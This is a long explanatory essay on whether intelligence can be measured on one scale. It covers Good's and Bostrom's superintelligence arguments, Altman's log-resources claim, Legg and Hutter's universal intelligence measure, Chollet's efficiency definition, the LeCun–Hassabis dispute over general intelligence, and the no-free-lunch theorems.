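# Whether intelligence is a single scalable quantity, and whether planning ability has limits

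## What do people mean when they say intelligence scales?

Intelligence is roughly the ability to learn, reason and plan. Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) also treat it as a quantity that a person or machine can have more or less of, and that engineers can increase by spending more on computers and data. People who forecast that machines will far outstrip humans tend to picture intelligence as a line, with animals low down, humans further up and a great deal of room above. A machine high on that line would supposedly come up with plans that no human could find or resist.

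People who say that intelligence "scales" often mean three things at once: that one number can express how intelligent something is, that this number can rise without limit or at least far beyond the human level, and that a higher number always brings better plans and, through them, more power over events. These claims are independent. Human height is a single number, but nobody expects a person to be ten metres tall. A higher chess rating goes with better plans at the board, but it gives the champion no particular power over anything else. A machine's abilities might also keep growing for a very long time without ever fitting on one scale.

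### From Good to Altman

The founding text is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

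Good's definition does not require intelligence to be a single number, because a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity comes out ahead however one weighs the activities. The rest of his argument depends on further assumptions. The explosion continues only if each machine is better than its designer at designing machines, and only if the room for improvement does not run out early. The remark about the last invention assumes that superior thinking is more or less enough to produce whatever people would otherwise have invented. An earlier essay comes closer to describing a single scale. In it, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more.

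Half a century later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that human-level machine intelligence "is not the final destination" and thought that progress would probably continue past the human level without slowing down. Wikipedia gives his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz does not qualify, because it is better than people only at chess. Like Good's, this definition requires superiority across many domains but leaves open whether ability in those domains is a single quantity.

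Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also treats intelligence as a single scale. He makes intelligence and final goals the perpendicular axes of a graph, and explains intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would really serve its goals, and so more likely to achieve them. He had already linked intelligence to power in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book. There he credits humanity's dominant position to its brains and calls brain power "arguably" the chief factor limiting the pace of civilisation.

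Bostrom's book even includes differential equations that treat intelligence as a single variable. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, collects his warnings about these equations. He wrote that the single dimension is a simplification, and that one could instead represent a mind's abilities as a surface in many dimensions. He also wrote that someone told that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would have no idea what it could do.

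*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, argues that Bostrom's argument uses "intelligence" in different senses at different points, so the warnings would not be enough. On this account, runaway self-improvement requires a quantity that feeds its own growth. The many powers Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire, from hacking to social manipulation, require an ability to do nearly everything people can. His view that a brilliant machine could pursue an absurd goal is most plausible if intelligence means only skill at prediction and planning. A commenter on the post called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve itself along several variables at once.

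In a 2023 post quoted by RCR Wireless, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". By AGI he means, loosely, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Those resources are chiefly data and computation, including the computation used to answer.

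Because this formula is logarithmic, raising spending from 1 million dollars to 10 million increases intelligence by as much as raising it from 10 million to 100 million. The gains never stop, but each one costs ten times as much as the last. Altman sees no reason for the spending to stop. He says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the social and economic value of equal steps in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Within a few lines, he treats intelligence as a single quantity with no ceiling in sight and an enormous payoff, although he writes about value where Bostrom writes about plans. He is less sweeping about particular machines, and expects that the software agent he describes would be very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others.

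### What "twice as intelligent" would require

Measurement scales differ in how much information their numbers carry. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, such as the finishing places in a race. Second place beat third, but you can't tell from the places alone by how much. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the gaps are meaningful too, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so two metres is twice as long as one metre whatever unit you measure them in.

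Saying that one mind is cleverer than another requires only a ranking. Saying that the gap between a mouse and a person is larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein requires an interval scale. Saying that one mind is twice as intelligent as another requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no intelligence.

People easily slide from one meaning of "scale" to another. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) presents an imaginary extended IQ scale on which a rat scores 10, a chimpanzee 30, a village idiot 60, the average person 100 and Einstein 200, and warns in capital letters that IQ does not actually work like this. The list is hardly controversial as a ranking. If it is an interval scale, the gap between Einstein and the average person is five times the gap between a chimpanzee and a rat. If it is a ratio scale, the average person is ten times as intelligent as a rat. Real IQ scores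 support none of these readings across species, because test-makers set the average at 100 and score each person by comparison with other people who took the test.

The same distinctions show how much Altman's formula takes for granted. Suppose that intelligence is simply

I = log₁₀ R

where R is the money spent. A model that cost 1,000 dollars then scores 3, and one that cost a million scores 6, apparently twice as much. Count the money in cents and the scores become 5 and 8. The gap is still 3, but the ratio has changed, so the formula gives an interval scale at best. If intelligence is only a ranking, even less survives. Any new set of scores that keeps the order would do equally well, including 10 to the power of each old score, and on those scores intelligence equals resources and the logarithm has vanished. So has the contrast between steady growth in intelligence and explosive growth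 in value. Altman needs a scale with meaningful gaps, and he seems to want one with ratios too when he predicts that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on intellectual capacity equivalent to that of everyone alive in 2025. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed a formal measure that would supply a number by definition; Altman's essay does not name a measure.

Even a ranking of intelligence assumes that any two systems can be put in order. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, treats the level of a system's intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text) were general but barely articulate, so neither clearly ranks above the other. Forms of superintelligence may also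 lack a clear order. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes his three forms and notes that they suit different tasks. One thinks faster, one consists of many smaller intellects working together, and one can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice.

### Planning a journey

A train journey can illustrate the terms used in the claim about plans. A traveller wants to reach a distant city by six in the evening and has to change trains twice. The traveller is the *agent*, the one who chooses what to do. The *state* is everything relevant to the journey at a given moment, such as the station, the time and the ticket. An *action* is anything the agent can do in that state, such as boarding the 10.15, waiting for the 10.40 or calling a taxi, and it leads to a new state. An *action trajectory* is the whole sequence of actions and states, from the front door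 to the hotel.

*Planning* means working out the consequences of actions before taking them, and choosing on that basis. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the agent works out those consequences, measured in steps (a traveller's next three trains) or in time (the next eight hours). To plan, an agent needs a way to predict what each action will lead to, called its *world model*. The traveller's world model might consist of a timetable and a memory that the second connection usually fails on Fridays.

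A traveller can get better at planning a journey by using more accurate information, looking further ahead or deciding faster, and can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. One who has a perfect timetable but checks only the next train may end up stranded at a junction. Another plans the whole route to the hotel but uses last year's timetable. A third plans the whole route with the right timetable but takes so long comparing alternatives that they miss the train.

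Some improvements in intelligence also have no effect on the result. Once the traveller has found the fastest route, further thought cannot produce a faster one. Yudkowsky's definition in *Superintelligent* allows for this. In every cognitive domain, a superintelligence either far outperforms any human or performs as well as possible. It cannot beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, because perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. A good plan also doesn't guarantee control over events. A flooded railway line stops both the brilliant traveller and the dull one, although the brilliant one may have thought to check the weather.

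### The objectors

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects to treating intelligence as a one-dimensional and potentially infinite quantity. He expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but argues that without it, the case for a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence becomes much weaker. MIRI replies that the case never needed a single scale. Davis grants that processing speed and memory size are real quantities, but says nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. He also accepts that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a man and a mouse, but argues that engineers won't necessarily cover the shorter distance in less time, because they know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people share. He adds that a human-level machine running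 ten times faster can do nothing that the slower one can't do for anyone willing to wait ten times as long.

Davis also disputes the inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular control over nature. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. A superintelligence might compare to people as a man does to a mouse, but it might also compare to them as an elephant does to a mouse.

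The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the whole picture. Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, sets out five "heresies":

- Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning.
- Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either (the AI researcher Yann LeCun likewise denies that human intelligence is general).
- Cost will constrain attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
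- No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
- Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Kelly's evidence against the ladder comes mostly from animals. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He argues that reason is probably finite because temperature, speed and space all are, as far as science knows, and he asks what evidence there is that the maximum lies far above the human level. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel takes the opposite view in Musser's article, where he calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Kelly calls the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back "thinkism". He says that curing cancer will take experiments, which no amount of thought about the existing literature can replace.

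Kelly also asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each additional level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels arrive one at a time. Altman later expressed much the same relation as a logarithm. Kelly took Kurzweil's answer as a sign that effort was growing exponentially while intelligence was not. Altman took his own version as a reason to invest more, so the two could accept the same curve and still disagree about the value of each further step.

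Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University in Vienna, raises a more basic objection in a September 2026 interview for *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026). Kelly thinks intelligence has many dimensions, but Crane denies that there is any hidden thing for those dimensions to measure. He holds that "intelligent" is a word of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational". People can think or act intelligently or unintelligently depending on the context, and someone with no gift for mathematics may be very good at understanding other people. He considers it a narrow stipulation to reserve the word for performance on IQ tests. Crane concludes that there is no single scale for people, machines and animals, and therefore no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence, though he accepts that there are real questions about what human cognitive capacities are. Good's original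 definition does not obviously depend on such a scale, since it describes a machine that outdoes everyone at every intellectual activity.

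## Can intelligence be defined as a single number?

The best-known attempt to define intelligence as a number is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started with about 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers (Legg and Veness, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011) and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, a dog or a computer program, a score between 0 and 1.

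### The universal intelligence formula

In their set-up, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses the number of heads in a toss of two coins and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern, as long as something counts as reward.

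The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Σ means that you work out the expression for every environment μ and add up the results. The terms are as follows:

- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over the different ways things might go.
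- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print it in a loop. A long random string has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

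Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The weights ensure that agents that expect simple patterns do well on average. They also mean that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the definition, because the theorem concerns averages that weight all problems equally.

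A few simple agents show how the formula works. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one complicated environment, but the formula gives that environment a tiny weight, and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards so far gets a higher score, because it can learn a little almost anywhere. Looking ahead also helps. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times the reward it would get for resting in that round. A program that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except for occasional random climbs, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs on purpose. With more complex agents, it is usually hard to prove which has the higher score. Legg and Hutter did not know how people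 would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare quite well with them.

No agent can score above 1, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It has unlimited time to compute its plans. At each step it considers every computable environment that might account for what it has observed so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then works out every way the future could unfold and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

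On this definition, intelligence cannot exceed 1, so nothing could be twice as intelligent as an agent that scored 0.6. But this limit is partly a convention, like marking an exam out of 100. Legg and Hutter limited the total reward so that infinite sums would stay finite. We can't infer from this limit how close people are to it, or how much more an agent could do if its score rose by 0.01.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure of K, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and you can't always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right output. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though no test can check for every possible regularity. A practical test could try an agent on a sample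 of environments and weight the results, and Legg and Veness later developed an approximation of that kind.

### Changing the reference machine

K is the length of the shortest program, but a program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. The formula therefore needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any other such computer can imitate it using a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to K. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but in this formula it appears in an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change the weight of an environment by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

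Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how large the effect could be, using a slightly different version of the formula in which later rewards can count for less. One can design an environment in which the first action chosen by AIXI, built on an ordinary reference machine, leads to "hell", with zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to "heaven", with the highest reward forever. One can then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight. Measured with the new machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. By a related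 method, Leike and Hutter could bring the score of any computable policy, including the policy of doing nothing, as close as they liked to the maximum.

AIXI can also go wrong if its designer builds it on a bad machine. Leike and Hutter describe one that makes AIXI nearly certain that any departure from an arbitrary routine will send it to hell. As long as AIXI expects a little reward from the routine, it sticks to it and never discovers that departing would be harmless. When predicting a string of zeros and ones, it could get stuck on a routine that is right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

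That is too strong as a description of everyday choices. Nobody would choose these machines in good faith, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. They did not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would put Deep Blue above a general learner. But excluding the unnatural machines requires a criterion for naturalness, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. You could insist on a machine that needs only short translators to and from some standard machine, but then you have to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats the problem as unresolved, and repeats that a bad choice of machine can prevent AIXI from ever converging on the best actions.

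### Efficiency in place of performance

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring performance alone, because developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in the relevant knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. If two students both get 90% in a French exam, but one grew up in Paris and the other started learning in January, the second has given much better evidence of being able to learn.

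Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) roughly restates this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

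Chollet's formal definition separates the learner from the skill program it produces. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is a learner, and each trained network is a skill program. The evaluation freezes the skill program and tests it in new situations. An intelligent process may therefore produce a superb chess program that doesn't have much intelligence itself.

Chollet measures how hard it is to generalise by comparing two programs. The first is the shortest program that would have performed as well as possible in training, and the second is the shortest that does well enough in the evaluation. The *generalisation difficulty* is the amount of extra information needed to get from the first program to the second, as a fraction of the second's length. If the second program is 1,000 bits long and producing it from the first takes 250 bits, the difficulty is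 0.25. If the first program already handles the new situations in the evaluation, the difficulty is zero, and success is no evidence of an ability to generalise.

Before any of this yields a number, someone has to make several choices:

- which tasks count, and how valuable it is to be good at each of them;
- what level of skill is enough to count as solving a task;
- what prior knowledge to assume (for human-like intelligence, Chollet suggests the basic notions of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry that people may be born with);
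- which reference machine to use, because the measure of difficulty again depends on the lengths of programs.

Chollet calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He does not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence, and he rejects the absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. He thinks researchers can at present measure intelligence meaningfully only against the tasks that matter to people. But he sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is the upper bound, and he allows that machines could generalise better than people or over a broader range. So one can reject a universal scale and still expect intelligence beyond the human level.

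The two definitions treat built-in knowledge differently. Legg and Hutter would count a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers as highly intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments, and they "simply do not care" how it works inside. For Chollet, those answers are prior knowledge, and the table has learned nothing. The ordinary meaning of "intelligence" seems to combine parts of both definitions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, similarly argues that efficient learning is clearly one manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably doesn't reduce to it.

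### Choosing the weights

Suppose that system A scores 90 on one task and 40 on another, while system B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A averages 65 and B averages 62.5, so A is ahead. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A gets 60 and B gets 63. The order changes when the weight of the first task drops below 5/11, or about 0.45, although neither system has become better or worse. Keeping the weights equal but marking the second task out of 200 instead of 100 would also put B ahead.

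The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this problem has no solution. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, except that it also mentions the use of information. To turn that into one number, you would have to sort all possible tasks into types, weight each type, score the system on each and combine the scores. You might add a rule that a disastrous result on an important task lowers the total. Each step can be done in many reasonable ways. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

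People can also disagree about how to sort tasks into types. Arithmetic might be one type or four, and if every type has the same weight, splitting it into four makes it count four times as much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also do not think that human tasks are a neutral standard. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea. Chollet openly accepts a human standard. Legg and Hutter try to avoid one by giving simpler tasks more weight, but measuring simplicity requires choosing a reference machine.

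In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) would rather ask how general a model is than how intelligent it is. They define generality as average performance over tasks that occur with given probabilities. These probabilities act as weights, because a task that occurs twice as often contributes twice as much to the average. They also warn against relying on the average alone, since two models can have the same mean score when one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. They therefore want to know how success declines as tasks get harder, which requires a second number and a scale of difficulty.

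Language models can rank differently on different tests. Dhar and colleagues compared models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work, and on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. The model that scored higher on the puzzles was not necessarily the one people preferred.

Still, different reasonable weightings may rank some pairs of systems the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for example, concede that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

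### When one system is better at everything

If a system C scores 95 and 70, it beats both A and B on both tasks, so it ranks first whatever positive weights we choose. Mathematicians say that C *dominates* the others. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, would dominate humanity in this sense.

Dominance determines the order, but the gaps between scores depend on how the tasks are weighted. C leads A by 17.5 points if the tasks have equal weight, but by only 7.5 if the first task has a weight of 0.9. Anyone who claims that C is twice as far ahead of A as it is of B must therefore defend a particular set of weights.

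Dominance also depends on limiting the list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other over all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, they can construct an environment that, from the moment the two make different choices, gives the first full reward forever and the second nothing. But hardly anyone cares about environments constructed for this purpose, and a machine could be better than people at every job people do without doing better in these environments.

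The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends loose comparisons of intelligence by analogy with size. It quotes a spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine can sensibly count as larger than a human, because height, weight and volume are different things. Everyone understands that an elephant is larger than a mouse, and "larger" is still a useful word even though comparing an elephant with a giraffe depends on whether you mean weight or height.

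Intelligence may be harder than size to capture in a single number. An animal twice as long as another of the same shape is also taller and heavier, so different measures of size tend to agree. Whether mental abilities correlate in a similar way is an empirical question, and the general factor is psychologists' main evidence that they do in people.

The post concedes that chimpanzees may beat adult humans at some things, but argues that this stopped mattering once people could irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and that chimpanzees now survive because people let them. A comment below the post adds that capable systems will learn to avoid what they are bad at, just as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. It also predicts that any system attempting something very big will still run into trouble because of some of its weaknesses. These are good reasons to think that a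 machine with gaps in its abilities could be dangerous, but they concern power and leave open whether intelligence is a single quantity.

### Realists and pluralists

Researchers often disagree about what the same test results mean. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many of these disagreements to two conceptions of intelligence. *Realists* believe intelligence is a single universal capacity that science can discover and that all intelligent systems have to some degree. *Pluralists* believe it consists of many capacities, each specific to a particular kind of agent and its surroundings, with no common measure for them.

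Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far they have gone and in which direction. This method suits open desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist says that ants and people use different methods for the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that the shared problem exists only in the description that scientists impose on both.

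Realists and pluralists also disagree about how to interpret the performance of language models, which improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and computation. Realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at the benchmarks they happened to choose. Oldenburg and colleagues' realist example is a 2023 paper by Bubeck and others, who described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Their pluralist is the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who warned that success at narrow tasks may not be a step towards general intelligence. She quoted an old joke that calling such success progress is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The pairing is a little unfair, because Mitchell was writing in 2021, before GPT-4 existed.

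Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Realists tend to see a real change in what the model can do, while pluralists suspect that the jump comes from how the tests are scored. If a problem has ten independent steps and only a completely correct answer gets credit, raising the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 95% raises the pass rate from about 11% to 60%, so an ability that seems to appear suddenly may have improved gradually.

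People also disagree about what an AI system's failures show. Bubeck and his colleagues attribute GPT-4's weaknesses in long-term planning to missing components that further work could supply. A pluralist would see the same weaknesses as evidence of a fundamentally different kind of cognition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are pluralists of a sort, but they caution against reading too much into a single mistake. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has broad abilities.

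Oldenburg and colleagues classify both Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's benchmark as realist, but the label fits neither very well, because Chollet rejects a universal scale and Legg and Hutter would give full marks to a look-up table. A total score doesn't require a single underlying ability. For example, a decathlete's points total combines results from events that draw on different abilities, such as the javelin and the 1,500 metres.

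Pluralism also has a difficulty, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If any strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Many researchers hold a view somewhere in between. For instance, someone might believe in a single universal process but still test each ability separately because no good universal test exists.

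Part of the dispute is factual, because realists have more reason to expect that a system that improves at one kind of task will improve at others. If abilities do tend to rise together, most sensible weightings will rank systems in much the same order, and it will matter far less that nobody can say which is correct.

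## Is human intelligence general, and can any intelligence be?

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the idea was "complete BS". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example, that people are terrible at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore many possible sequences of moves. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he made the same point and called the term AGI a misnomer.

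Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning, but wrote that a general system can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. He also thought LeCun had overlooked how remarkable it is that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

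LeCun and his co-authors make his side of the argument at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were. They argue that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that they feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

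A memory of a trillion bits can represent almost none of the possible rules for turning the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. Writing out one such rule in full requires a table with a row for each combination of answers, which is 2⁵⁰ rows, or about 10¹⁵. Each row can hold a yes or a no, so the number of different rules is about 2 to the power of 10¹⁵. The memory has only 2 to the power of 10¹² possible states, and each state can represent at most one rule.

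We learn little from either claim about what people can do. Someone with unlimited paper could work through a chess program by hand and beat the world's best player, but the game would take centuries. That is generality in Hassabis's sense, but it has little practical use. Nearly all the rules in LeCun's sliver argument are random tables of answers, which nobody needs to learn. The range of useful problems that one system can learn in a reasonable time matters more.

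### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Many people consider him the greatest chess player ever, so he shows how far a human can adapt to chess. Yet computers play far better, and it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that does.

This is a good argument against treating the human level as a ceiling, but a weaker one against human generality, because it concerns how well people do things rather than how many things they can learn to do. Someone who can learn chess, plumbing and Portuguese has broad abilities even if a machine is better at all three.

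The paper then sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. One axis separates systems that can *do* tasks straight away from systems that can *learn* to do them. The other is the range of tasks, for which there are four options:

- anything at all;
- anything important;
- anything humans can do;
- anything important that humans can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they find that the popular ones fail. They argue that Legg and Hutter's universal measure is not feasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They find Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, inconsistent because it equates generality with a human range of tasks. They reject OpenAI's definition, which refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because such work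 is only a subset of tasks and because nobody could test a system on an ever-growing list of jobs.

They propose aiming for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) instead. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Like Chollet, they emphasize learning, but they reject his view that researchers should use human intelligence as the benchmark.

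SAI has some of the same problems. Any ranking of systems by how fast they learn still depends on which tasks you choose and how you weight them. Its definition also covers only tasks with "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave for others to define.

Much of the dispute is about words. A machine that could learn to outperform people at everything they do would more than meet Hassabis's definition of AGI once it had learned. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that LeCun and Hassabis both considered the language models of the time well short of human-level intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis has since said AGI is possible within five years.

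But there is also a disagreement about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from many specialized AI systems, perhaps working together. They say, for example, that the AI that predicts how proteins fold should not also be the one that does our laundry. They support this partly with a mathematical theorem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search methods. In their setup, there is a finite set of places to look and a finite set of possible values, and a problem f assigns one value to each place. A search method looks in one place at a time, never returns to the same place, and can use everything it has found so far to decide where to look next. After m looks, its score depends only on the values it has found and the order in which it found them.

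The theorem is that for any two methods a and b, any number of looks m, any way of scoring c and any score k,

Σ [c(S(f, m, a)) = k] = Σ [c(S(f, m, b)) = k]

Here S(f, m, a) is the sequence of values that method a finds in its first m looks at problem f. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false, and Σ adds up the results over every possible problem. Method a therefore gets each score on exactly as many problems as method b does, so their averages are equal, even if one of them searches at random.

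An example with three boxes shows how it works. Each box contains a coin (1) or nothing (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. The aim is to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. The table shows how many boxes each of three methods opens, counting three if there is no coin.

| Arrangement | Left to right | Right to left | Middle, left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
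| 001 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.75** | **1.75** | **1.75** |

Each method opens a single box in four of the arrangements, two boxes in two of them, and three boxes in the other two. The methods differ only in which arrangements those are. Choosing boxes cleverly doesn't help, because you can't infer anything about the unopened boxes from what you have already seen. If the first box is empty, for example, four arrangements remain, and each unopened box contains a coin in exactly two of them.

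A similar theorem applies to learning. If someone sees what is in two of the boxes and guesses what is in the third, any rule they follow will be right in four of the eight arrangements.

### When problems have something in common

Now suppose whoever fills the boxes always starts from the right, so only 000, 001, 011 and 111 occur, all equally often. Searching from right to left takes 1.5 openings on average, and searching from left to right takes 2.25.

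Suppose instead that the coins start from the left end half the time and from the right end the other half. Going straight along the row from either end now takes 1.875 openings on average, while trying one end, then the other, then the middle takes 1.75. So a method based on a vague but correct assumption beats a specialist over the whole range of problems, although it does not beat the 1.5 that a specialist achieves when the coins start from its own end.

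In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all optimization methods perform equally well on average. Any two problems that contain the same values in a different order must be equally likely. For example, 001 must be as likely as 010 and 100. This condition fails when nearby points tend to have similar values, as when neighboring places on a map have similar temperatures or similar oven settings give similar results. Igel and Toussaint argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

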